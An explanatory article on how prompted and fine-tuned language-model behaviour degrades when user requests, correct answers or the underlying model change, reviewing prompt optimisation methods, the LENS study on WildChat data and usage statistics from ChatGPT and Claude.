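# How fixed prompts and fine-tuned behaviour hold up when a language model's users and tasks change

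## What a fixed behaviour specification is and what can change around it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. It computes which token is likely to come next from all the text so far and from its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer set during training. A company that builds a product on such a model wants it to behave in a particular way, for example to keep to the company's own business and apply its returns policy correctly. A behaviour specification is the text in which the company describes this behaviour. It is usually a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before every conversation.

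Someone writes the behaviour specification, tests it on the requests they know about, and deploys it. Later, the customers or the policy change, or the supplier retires the model. Few studies have compared how prompted and trained versions of the same behaviour hold up under the same change, so most of the evidence comes from studies designed to measure something else.

### Behaviour in the prompt and behaviour in the weights

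A system prompt works because the model computes every token from all the text before it. If the prompt includes "refunds only within 30 days", the model is more likely to refuse a customer who asks for a refund on day 40. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which also serve thousands of other products with other prompts. The behaviour therefore lasts only as long as the text is there. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that a system prompt has to work within whatever training has already built into the model.

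System prompts can be long, and parts of them go out of date. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. A rough automatic classifier put about 58% of all the words under tool use and protocol and about 5% under safety policy, which is why the paper likens the prompts to configuration files. One prompt of 34,900 words contained 922 references that can go out of date, such as dates, web addresses and model names, though many were repeats. Most of the collection consists of leaks that nobody can verify. The 31 prompts that Anthropic published are more reliable. In those for its Sonnet models, an average of 1,319 words were added or removed between consecutive releases, with a replaced word counted twice. Many prompts in use are much shorter. *Measuring Agents in Production*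 (2025), a survey of deployed AI agents with 20 in-depth case studies, found that 52% used prompts of under 500 tokens.

Fine-tuning stores the behaviour in the model's weights instead of the prompt. The operator trains the model further on examples of the replies it wants, until such replies become probable without any instruction. Because the behaviour is tied to those weights, the operator has to train again when the supplier releases a new model. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* gave this as a reason to avoid fine-tuning, and 14 of the 20 cases used models as the supplier delivered them.

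Both kinds of specification are fixed in the sense that they stay the same after deployment until somebody edits them. A customer who corrects the assistant may get a better answer later in the same conversation, but the correction does not change the system prompt or the weights. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the company periodically updates the prompt that opens every conversation in its Claude apps, and that these updates do not reach developers who call the model through its programming interface. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, pointed to the entry for one model, Haiku 4.5, which has a prompt from October 2025 and a revised one from January 2026.

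That leaves us to compare which kind of specification gets worse more slowly when the conditions around it change, and which is easier to repair. The same kind may not be better on both counts. For example, a prompt that goes wrong twice as often as a fine-tuned model may still be the better choice if it can be fixed in an afternoon.

### Prompt optimisation and what it means to compile

Writing a prompt by hand is trial and error. Prompt optimisation hands the trial and error to a program, which searches for the prompt with the best score on a set of examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, write the goal as

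$$p^{o} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,r(\mathrm{LLM}(p,x),\,y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the correct answer, and *P* is the distribution from which these pairs are drawn. The function *r* scores the model's output against *y*, and 𝒵 is the set of candidate prompts. The objective is to find the prompt with the highest expected score on requests drawn from *P*. Methods developed since 2023 still have this objective. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) observes that recent optimisers all maximise the same expected reward and differ in how they find improvements. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) states the same objective, with the model's weights explicitly held fixed and a cap on the number of trial runs.

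The best prompt under this formula is best only for one *P* and one model. The objective does not count how well a prompt does on requests that *P* leaves out.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming framework of the same name and brought the word "compile" into this field. In ordinary software, a compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a particular chip, and a different chip needs a fresh compilation. DSPy treats prompts the same way. The developer writes a short program that declares the input and output of each step (such as "question" and "answer") and supplies a few training inputs and a metric. The compiler runs the program on those inputs and keeps the runs that pass the metric. It uses the steps of those runs as candidate worked examples and searches for the selection that scores best on validation data. The chosen examples can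 go into the prompt of a model whose weights stay frozen or serve as training data for fine-tuning.

On grade-school maths problems, this raised the development-set score of a GPT-3.5 program that reasons step by step from 50.0% to 80.3%. Using examples with human-written reasoning gave 78.6%. For questions that need several look-ups, Khattab and colleagues compiled one program into a prompted version using GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned version using a model with 770 million parameters. The prompted version got 48.7% of answers exactly right and the fine-tuned version got 39.3%. The two models differ enormously in size, so these scores don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better. Both models are also long obsolete, but the idea of treating the prompt as an output, and regenerating it when its inputs change, has lasted.

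Recompilation means regenerating the prompt for fresh data or a new model, either by running the search again or by rewriting the prompt by hand. DSPy's *FAQs*, an older page, lists changes to the data, the program's control flow or the target model as reasons to recompile, and gives an example run that made 3,200 calls to the model, took six minutes and cost $3. DSPy's optimiser documentation gives about $2 and ten minutes for a typical simple run. These figures cover only the search. Someone still has to notice that the prompt needs work, collect recent requests and find a way to score the answers, which will often cost far more than $2. Few operators have a search to rerun, so for most products recompiling means editing the prompt by hand. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 9% of deployed agents used a prompt optimiser, while people wrote the prompts for 79%, with or without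 a model's help.

### Four changes, and a fifth thing that resembles them

Take an online retailer with a support assistant. Its system prompt describes the shop's policies, and for each message the assistant has to reach the right outcome: track the parcel, refund, replace, or pass the customer to a human. The retailer tuned the prompt on last year's messages. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the requests or correct answers a system was built on and those it now meets. Statisticians sort such shifts by which part of the distribution moves. A joint distribution splits in two ways,

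$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

and each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In a covariate shift, the requests change but the rule linking request to answer stays the same. For example, the retailer starts selling electric bikes, and people write in about batteries. The right way to handle these messages is the same as it would have been last year, but the prompt's author never saw any like them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

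A label shift changes how common each correct answer is, while the kinds of messages that belong to each answer stay the same. Suppose the retailer's courier goes bankrupt. Customers with lost parcels write the same kinds of messages as before, but there are many more of these customers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which uses the older name "prior probability shift", warns that the difference from covariate shift is subtle. The courier example shows why, because "My parcel is ten days late" used to mean a delay in most cases and now usually means a loss. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to an ambiguous message depends on how common each outcome is, so a prompt that tells the assistant to reassure people about late parcels is based on last year's frequencies.

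Concept shift is a change in the rule itself. For example, if the retailer cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30, customers send the same messages, but the right answer changes for anyone on day 45. This is the easiest shift to repair, because editing one line may be enough, but it is also the easiest to miss. If the retailer's test set still holds the old answers, the score stays high while customers get wrong information. Software engineers often use coarser terms. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), for example, uses "data drift" for changes in the inputs and "concept drift" for changes in the link between inputs and desired outputs.

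The last change is to the model, while *P* stays the same. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, says a model version usually lasts twelve to eighteen months after general release and warns that its successor may interpret the same prompt differently. The retailer may not learn of the change, because providers can update the weights behind an unchanged programming interface. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) links such updates to lower accuracy and to refusals of requests that the earlier version handled.

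"Drift" is also often used for a separate problem, in which a model tends to follow its opening instructions less closely as a single conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 result of significant drift within eight rounds. The suspected cause is the model's attention mechanism, which gives the system prompt less weight relative to later text as the conversation grows. *DIAL* (2026) gives the same explanation. In the simulated conversations of *Drift No More?* (2025), divergence levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it.

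This happens even on launch day, before anything in the world has changed, and it starts again with each new conversation. The retailer can distinguish it from the effects of outside change by plotting errors against both turn number and calendar date. If errors rise with turn number, the remedy is reminders or shorter conversations. Errors that rise with the date, at the same turn, are probably due to one of the four changes above, and repeating an out-of-date instruction will not fix them.

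### A fall in score and a re-optimisation gap

Suppose the retailer's messages come in two types. Type A covers deliveries and returns, and the assistant handles 95% of these correctly. Type B covers faults and warranties, and it handles 60% of these correctly. Last year 90% of messages were type A, so overall accuracy was 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. This year only 60% are type A, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81%. Accuracy has fallen by 10.5 points, although the assistant handles each type of message exactly as it did before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this pattern as sub-population shift, in which the data come from several groups whose proportions change.

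We can't tell from the fall in score whether the prompt has decayed. Warranty cases may be so hard that no prompt would get this model above 60% on them. Or last year's author may have had little reason to work on cases that made up a tenth of the traffic, and a prompt with more about warranties and less about parcels might now do better. Suppose such a prompt exists and gets 90% on type A and 80% on type B.

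| | Type A | Type B | Overall at 90/10 | Overall at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 81% |
| Rewritten prompt | 90% | 80% | 89% | 86% |

Last year the old prompt was the better choice. The old and rewritten prompts score the same at a mix of 80/20, and beyond that the rewritten one scores higher. At 60/40 it leads by 5 points. This lead is the re-optimisation gap, which is the score on new data of a prompt optimised for that data, minus the old prompt's score on the same data. The other 5.5 points of the old prompt's 10.5-point fall come from harder work, and this rewrite cannot recover them. If there were no better prompt, the gap would be zero, but the old prompt's score would still have fallen by 10.5 points.

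Li and colleagues built their experiments on this comparison. They optimised one prompt on a source group and another on a target group, then scored both on the target group. The gap between the two scores was large for some pairs of groups and very small for others. The gap can even be negative, meaning the source group's prompt scores higher, because a search over a handful of examples does not always find the best prompt.

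The reasoning is older than prompts. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, argues that the damage from a shift should be measured by holding the test data fixed and varying the training data. One of its tasks is detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields, with European fields for training and North American ones for testing. A low score in North America might only mean that the wheat there is harder to detect because it grows more densely. To check this, a second model is trained on a mixture that includes some North American fields, and both models are tested on the same North American data. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the one trained on the original data scored 49.6%, so the task was learnable and the shift caused most of the drop in performance. The same control takes much less compute for prompts, because it requires a new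 prompt search rather than a new training run, but it still needs new cases with known answers.

A method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, goes further and splits the fall itself. Let *P* be the old data and *Q* the new, and let *S* be a distribution over the inputs that are common in both. Write $R_P(x)$ for the expected error on input *x* under the old link between inputs and answers, and $R_Q(x)$ for the same under the new link. The rise in error is then

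$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term grows when hard but familiar cases become more frequent, the second when the right answers to familiar inputs change, and the third when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before. Cai and colleagues give the example of an employment prediction model trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, where its accuracy drops from 70% to 61%. If the first term dominates, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the second is large, it may be necessary to collect new labels or find new input variables. If the third is large, the remedy is to add examples of the people who were missing from the old data.

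For the retailer the middle term is zero, because the assistant's accuracy on each type has not changed. All 10.5 points come from the other two terms, about 2.9 from the opening term and 7.6 from the closing one under the paper's preferred choice of *S*, though Cai and colleagues caution that the division between those two can be somewhat arbitrary. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images, so applying it to a prompted assistant is an extrapolation. From this result, the retailer would conclude that the policy text is still correct and that it should look at warranty messages. Only the re-optimisation gap can show whether a better prompt for those messages exists, and to measure it the retailer has to write or search for that prompt.

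## How ChatGPT users' requests changed, and what that did to models trained on earlier ones

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, ran a comparison similar to the re-optimisation one on real requests, but with fine-tuned models instead of prompts. They trained one model on requests from one period, group of users or place, and a second model on requests from another. They then tested both models on new requests from the second period, group or place. They call this method LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift).

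The requests come from *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations with two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and recorded the conversations of everyone who agreed to publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Nobody needed an account, so researchers treat each address as one user, which is only roughly right. Zhao and colleagues warn that most visitors probably had some connection to IT.

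Seegmiller and Preum kept the English conversations and took the first request and first answer from each, about 479,000 pairs.

### How the 192 pairings work

They divided the requests by time, user group and place. They sorted the requests by date and split them into twelve equal parts of about 40,000, which they call months. They grouped users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and how many requests they sent per day (low, medium or high). This gave eight groups instead of nine, because late users with low volume had too little data. The places were nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

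The study pairs source data with target data, covering every ordered pair of user groups (56) and of places (72), plus 64 pairings of an earlier training period with a later test month. For each pairing, Seegmiller and Preum trained two models to imitate the answers that OpenAI's models had given. The source model was trained on the source data, and the other, which they call the oracle, was trained on the target data, excluding the test requests. Each training set had 10,000 examples, or 5,000 for places.

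They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They trained them with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. The source model and the oracle then answered the same 100 target requests, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model used as the LLM judge, picked the better answer or declared a tie, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

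### Measuring how far the requests moved

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift with MAUVE, a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) for comparing machine-written text with human text. A language model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. A clustering program then uses these lists to sort the training requests and the later ones into a shared set of groups. The histogram *P* shows the share of training requests in each group, and *Q* shows the share of later requests.

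The usual measure of how badly one histogram *R* describes another histogram *P* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P|R)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. It becomes infinite if *P* contains a group that *R* lacks altogether, which happens often with real text. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare both histograms with a blend of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and plot the point

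$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

for every blend between 0 and 1, where *c* is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with almost no groups in common score close to 0.

The retailer's messages went from 90% deliveries and 10% warranties to 60% and 40%. An equal blend of the two mixes is 75% deliveries and 25% warranties. The two mixes' divergences from this blend are about 0.05 and 0.07, so with *c* = 1 the point is at (0.95, 0.93), close to the corner that represents no change. A MAUVE score measures only changes in what people asked, not whether the right answers changed.

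Scores also depend on sample size. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts for each model they scored, while LENS used 1,000 requests on each side of a comparison. Seegmiller and Preum allowed for this by scoring 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection. These pairs averaged 0.96, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the lower scores reported below.

| | Time | User group | Place | Random samples |
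|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (MAUVE) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Source model lost | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
| Source model won | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Tie | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |
| Lost, leaving out ties | 54% | 98% | 99% | – |

A cruder measure based on shared words and phrases put the three kinds of shift in the same order.

The score of 0.05 for places is so low that it probably reflects more than geography. One of the supposedly English requests from Paris is in French. Both of the Pennsylvania requests that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for scripts about college sports, so similar requests from one or two prolific users probably contributed to the score. A handful of people can easily shape the overall pattern of requests from a place with a few thousand.

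### What "73% loss" means

The study's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the source models lost, averaged over all pairings. It doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, because the judge recorded only which answer it preferred. A model that was slightly worse on every request would lose 100% of the time, and so would one that produced gibberish.

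The average also hides how much the three results differ. For time, the older model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Leaving out ties, it lost about 54%, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. The seven-point gap is visible only when the pairings are pooled, because a single pairing has 100 requests, which gives a chance error of about nine points on the gap.

Seegmiller and Preum report that both the shift and the loss rate grow with the lag between training and testing. In one of their examples, a model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of comparisons and won about 30%. But loss rates across the time pairings had a standard deviation of about five points. That is roughly what chance alone would give with 100 requests per pairing, so any effect of the lag on loss rates must be small by comparison.

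### Why models lose twice as often across user groups

Requests from different user groups are slightly more similar, as measured by MAUVE, than requests from different time periods. Yet the source model loses comparisons twice as often across user groups as across time periods. For example, requests from Tokyo and California have a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average between time periods, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian requests. Something other than the measured shift must therefore explain the difference.

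Overlapping training data explains part of it. The oracle for month 7 is trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, and the older model in the example above is trained on months 0 to 3. Half of the oracle's examples therefore come from the same months as the older model's, and only about an eighth come from month 7 itself, so the two models are bound to be similar. For the last month in the study, the share from the month itself is only a twelfth. When the comparison is between user groups, the two training sets share no users, so the oracle is trained entirely on the target group.

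This design is realistic for changes over time, since a company that retrains usually keeps its old data. It measures the gain from retraining on all the data so far. The study did not test a model trained only on the latest month, which might beat the older model by more, or might do worse for lack of variety.

The answers that the models learned from also changed over the year. About 76% of WildChat conversations used GPT-3.5 and 24% used GPT-4, but Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money, and from January 2024 it handled more conversations than the GPT-3.5 one. OpenAI also updated the models, and Zhao and colleagues attribute a sharp fall in toxic replies after June 2023 mainly to one of these updates. A later oracle therefore had different and probably better answers to imitate, which could help it on any request, old or new. Testing both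 models on early requests as well would have shown whether this was happening, but the time pairings compare them only on later requests.

Better training answers in one group don't explain the results for user groups and places. The study tests each pair in both directions, so a model trained on early users is tested on late users' requests, and vice versa. If one group simply had better answers to learn from, its model would do better on both groups' requests, and the two results would cancel out on average. Instead, the model trained on the same group that wrote the requests does better almost every time.

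The judge could also have favoured one answer because of its position. LLM judges can prefer whichever answer they read first, so the usual precaution is to show each pair in both orders. Seegmiller and Preum don't mention doing this, only instructing GPT-4o to avoid position bias. If the oracle's answer always came in the favoured position, the bias might explain much of a 44-to-37 result. It could hardly explain 87 to 2, because a bias that strong would also have shown up on the time axis.

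That leaves repeated requests. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English conversations in WildChat before any exclusions, and Seegmiller and Preum report 479,000 after keeping only unique requests, so removing duplicates seems to have removed almost nothing. But heavy users often paste the same template with one detail changed, so unique requests can still be nearly identical. An oracle trained on these users' requests may have been trained on near-copies of the test questions, along with OpenAI's answers. This is an advantage for an operator whose customers do repeat themselves, but it comes more from memorizing particular templates than from learning about a population.

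Templates can't be the full explanation either. They should help most in the high-volume groups and least among occasional users, but loss rates across user groups had a standard deviation of only about four points, again close to what chance would produce. Similarity varied much more than that, so it is odd that the loss rate was nearly constant.

Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to find out how MAUVE behaves when nothing has shifted, but they report no equivalent check for the judged comparisons. A simple control would be to compare two models trained on separate samples from the same user group. Each should win equally often. If the one labelled "oracle" still won 80% of the time, the procedure would be at fault. Without this check, the result for user groups is reasonable evidence that behaviour learned from one population suits another less well, but weak evidence of how much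 less. The size of the effect over time is more believable, but it combines the effects of changing requests and changing answers.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned every model they compared and did not test prompting as an alternative. Their study shows fine-tuned behaviour becoming outdated, but neither result shows how a system prompt would have fared.

### What was different about the later requests

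Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of requests for each kind of shift and found that later requests tended to be longer and more specific, with explicit instructions about format. One early request was for sentences using the word "impartial", while a later one assigned the model the role of writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and gave it a structure and guidelines to follow. High-volume users often sent templates, including one for getting only a very short reply to an inserted message. Low-volume users asked about a wider range of things in less regular ways.

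These pairs exaggerate the contrast by design, because each matches one of the most typical source requests with one of the target requests least like the source data. They are useful for identifying new kinds of request but are poor evidence of how common those requests are. The Midjourney example may also largely reflect one popular template, since *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, shows Midjourney prompt-writing as a distinct cluster in WildChat.

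A larger study, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), only partly supports the claim that users write more elaborate requests over time. It compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using average sentence length as a stand-in for complexity. In Copilot, average sentence length rose about one and a half times between April and September 2024. In WildChat it fell slightly by one analysis, though elsewhere the paper describes complexity as rising in both. Sentence length doesn't measure request length, since a long template can consist of short sentences, but the claim is still far from settled for WildChat.

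Users' requests changed a great deal. According to Hicke and Tomlinson's automatic classification, requests to generate text grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations, while simple factual look-ups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. In Copilot, look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. More involved research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% in Copilot but fell by half in WildChat.

Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 individual Copilot users and found that their habits mostly stayed the same. A user's sentences grew 6–10% more complex over time, but changes across the whole population were about three times as large. People who joined later behaved differently from the start. They cite *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) for a similar result in WildChat, where how users phrased requests settled within their first three to five conversations. On this evidence, an operator should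 expect more change from an influx of new customers than from existing customers changing their habits.

WildChat is an unusual dataset for studying these changes. Its mix of tasks is closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of occasional users, and many conversations appear to be automated. Hicke and Tomlinson cut off their data at September 2024 because templated requests dominate the later months. The data in LENS ends before then, but it still comes from hobbyists and professionals who went looking for a free chatbot on a developers' site.

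### Who uses assistants, and for what, since 2024

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's data to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts, sampled between May 2024 and June 2025. In the year to June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but non-work messages grew faster.

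The topics shifted as well:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |

A general assistant optimised for the July 2024 mix of requests would have given writing one and a half times the weight that matched its share a year later. Some of the shifts in the mix came from changes to ChatGPT itself. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI had released a new image generator, and stayed above their old level after the spike faded. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share of requests for technical help shrank partly because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT.

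The users changed too. In the first months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, about 80% of active users whose names suggest a gender had typically masculine first names. By June 2025 that share had fallen to 48%. Use grew faster in low- and middle-income countries than elsewhere, and people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

Chatterji and colleagues, however, attribute the move away from work mainly to changes within each cohort of people who signed up in the same period, rather than to newcomers. This is compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's findings, because they tracked individuals rather than cohort averages, over six months and on another product. A cohort's average can move because its members change their habits, or because those who chat about recipes start sending more messages and those who draft reports send fewer, so an operator can't rule out drift just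 because the customer list has stayed the same.

Anthropic publishes similar figures for Claude in its Economic Index reports, which distinguish automated use, in which people hand over a task, from augmented use, in which they work through it with the model. An earlier edition found that automated use had overtaken augmented use on Claude.ai, but the January 2026 edition reported a reversal (Anthropic, 2026). Between August and November 2025, augmented use rose five points to 52% of conversations and automated use fell four points to 45%. Anthropic names new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, as possible causes. A team that had rewritten its behaviour specification expecting automated use to keep growing would have been wrong within three months.

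The change has been slower since. Augmented use was 53% in February, according to the trade publication PPC Land's report on the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*. That edition uses Anthropic's sample from a single week in February, so a one-point difference may not reflect a real change.

Business use is changing differently from consumer chat. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of business traffic through Claude's API in November 2025, up from 28% in August. On Claude.ai, the equivalent share rose only from 23% to 24%. A company with one narrow application may therefore see little of the change found in consumer chat. It needs a record of its own traffic to judge how quickly its requests are changing, because the ChatGPT figures are a poor guide.

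## Optimised prompts tested on groups they were not built for

LENS tested only fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on prompts in 2023, using a version of GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) that OpenAI has long since replaced. They optimised prompts for 16 groups of data and tested each prompt on the other groups for the same task. Their results are some of the most direct measurements of the re-optimisation gap for prompts. The groups come from public datasets, such as restaurant and product reviews, so they only approximate the changing users of one product.

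### How APE writes a prompt

Li and colleagues used Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE; Zhou et al., 2023), which asks a language model to guess an instruction from examples. For the review task, they divided 36 labelled reviews into six sets. They told the model that each set was the work of a friend following a hidden instruction, and had it complete the sentence "The instruction is to", which gave six candidate prompts. APE scored each candidate on another 36 labelled reviews and kept the best one. It can then paraphrase that prompt and test the variants, but Li and colleagues skipped this step because it made little difference on their tasks.

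The printed prompts are two or three sentences long and contain no worked examples, so they are far simpler than the system prompts of most commercial assistants.

The 16 groups cover six tasks. In four of them, the model judges the sentiment of reviews, answers commonsense questions, answers questions about a passage, or chooses the next reply in a dialogue. In the other two, natural language inference and textual entailment, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. Pairing every group with every other group for the same task, in both directions, gives 30 pairings. Li and colleagues ran each search five times with fresh examples and averaged the results.

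### Gaps from nothing to 43 points

| Source group | Target group | Source prompt on target | Target's own prompt | Re-optimisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Flipkart | 78.4 | 85.1 | 6.7 |
| Flipkart | Yelp | 69.1 | 79.7 | 10.6 |
| SocialIQA | OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 80.1 | 8.9 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 | −4.3 |
| DROP, numbers | DROP, text spans | 20.1 | 63.1 | 43.0 |
| DROP, text spans | DROP, numbers | 57.7 | 51.9 | −5.8 |
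| MNLI | ANLI | 45.4 | 46.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | HANS | 67.2 | 68.4 | 1.2 |

Yelp's reviews are mostly of restaurants and local businesses, while Flipkart's come from an Indian online shop. SocialIQA asks about social situations and OpenbookQA about elementary science. DROP asks questions about a passage, and Li and colleagues split it by whether the answer is a number or text. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, where an answer gets partial credit for overlapping with the correct one.

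Reviews, commonsense questions and DROP account for 20 of the 30 pairings. The median gap among these is about six points, and four of the gaps are negative. The last two rows of the table cover natural language inference and textual entailment, where the gaps are very small. This is surprising because ANLI and HANS are collections of deliberately tricky cases that researchers use to test whether a model copes with unfamiliar data.

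Some of the searches gave very different results from run to run. Prompts optimised on IMDB's film reviews averaged 76.9 on Flipkart, about eight points below Flipkart's own, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 13.4, so one or two bad prompts could account for the whole gap. An operator who runs the search once gets only one of these prompts, and a bad one may still look fine on the source data. The gap from Yelp to Flipkart is more reliable, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.9 for the two sets of prompts.

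### What the prompts told the model to do

The 43-point gap arose because the best prompt for DROP's number questions describes the output as "a numerical value that directly answers the question asked". On questions whose answers are names or phrases, that instructs the model to give the wrong kind of answer. Anyone who read the prompt could have predicted this failure. The text-span prompt specifies "a single word or phrase", which doesn't rule out a number, and it did better than the number prompt even on number questions.

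Something similar may have happened with the reviews. The best prompt for Flipkart asks the model to classify reviews "as either positive or negative", although the task also has a neutral label. The model is likely to misjudge any neutral Yelp review with that prompt. The Yelp prompt lists all three labels but opens by asking for feedback on experiences such as dining and shopping. Li and colleagues suggest that such background details make a prompt work less well on other groups, though they didn't test this by deleting the details.

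The retailer from earlier could make the same mistake. If none of the 36 example messages called for a replacement, the optimiser might write a prompt that doesn't list replacement as a possible outcome.

### What predicts the size of the gap

Li and colleagues tried to explain the gaps with two measures of shift: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' label distributions, and how similarly the groups rank words by frequency. Both work fairly well for reviews. Amazon's reviews are the closest to Flipkart's on both, and the Amazon prompt scored 85.6 on Flipkart, about the same as Flipkart's own prompt.

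For commonsense questions, the label measure predicts the wrong result. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, has a label divergence of 0.38 from SocialIQA, while OpenbookQA has 1.59. Yet on SocialIQA the PIQA prompt scored 68.9 and the OpenbookQA prompt 79.9. The labels are the letters of the multiple-choice options, so their mix depends partly on how many options each question has. Word similarity correctly predicted the better source for SocialIQA and PIQA but not for OpenbookQA. PIQA's wording is closer to OpenbookQA's than SocialIQA's is, yet on OpenbookQA the PIQA prompt scored 69.2 and the SocialIQA prompt 71.2. Li and colleagues caution that neither measure can be compared across tasks or target groups, and they leave the question open.

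The researchers suggest that the OpenbookQA prompt beat SocialIQA's own because OpenbookQA's questions are more varied. They pooled equal samples of questions from the three commonsense datasets and counted the distinct words. OpenbookQA's sample contained 58% of those words and SocialIQA's contained 43%. A more varied source might produce a prompt that suits more kinds of question. The result was consistent across the five runs, so one unlucky search doesn't explain it. But with only three datasets, we can't separate the effect of variety from that of OpenbookQA's other differences.

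### Generalized Prompt Optimization

An operator usually has plenty of new messages but no correct answers for them. Li and colleagues designed a remedy for this situation, called Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO). It works in three steps:

1. Generate six prompts from different parts of the labelled source data, as APE does.
2. Answer each new input with all six prompts, and keep the most common answer as its label if enough of the prompts agree. The threshold was five out of six for reviews and commonsense questions, and two out of six for DROP.
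3. Repeat the kept examples until there are as many as in the source data, mix the two sets, and run APE on the mixture.

| Prompt | Yelp to Flipkart | SocialIQA to OpenbookQA | DROP numbers to text spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE on source data | 78.4 | 71.2 | 20.1 |
| APE, also shown unlabelled target inputs | 80.3 | 77.5 | 16.1 |
| GPO | 80.5 | 78.7 | 27.7 |
| APE with correct target labels | 85.1 | 80.1 | 63.1 |
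| Plain human-written prompt | 80.0 | 60.0 | 37.1 |

GPO closed about a third of the gap on Flipkart and five sixths of it on OpenbookQA, and scores on the source groups barely changed. APE did nearly as well on both datasets when it was shown some unlabelled target inputs while writing the prompt, so most of the improvement didn't need the labels. The labelling helped more when Li and colleagues ran all six final prompts on every Flipkart review and took a vote, which raised GPO's score to 84.5 but required six model calls per review.

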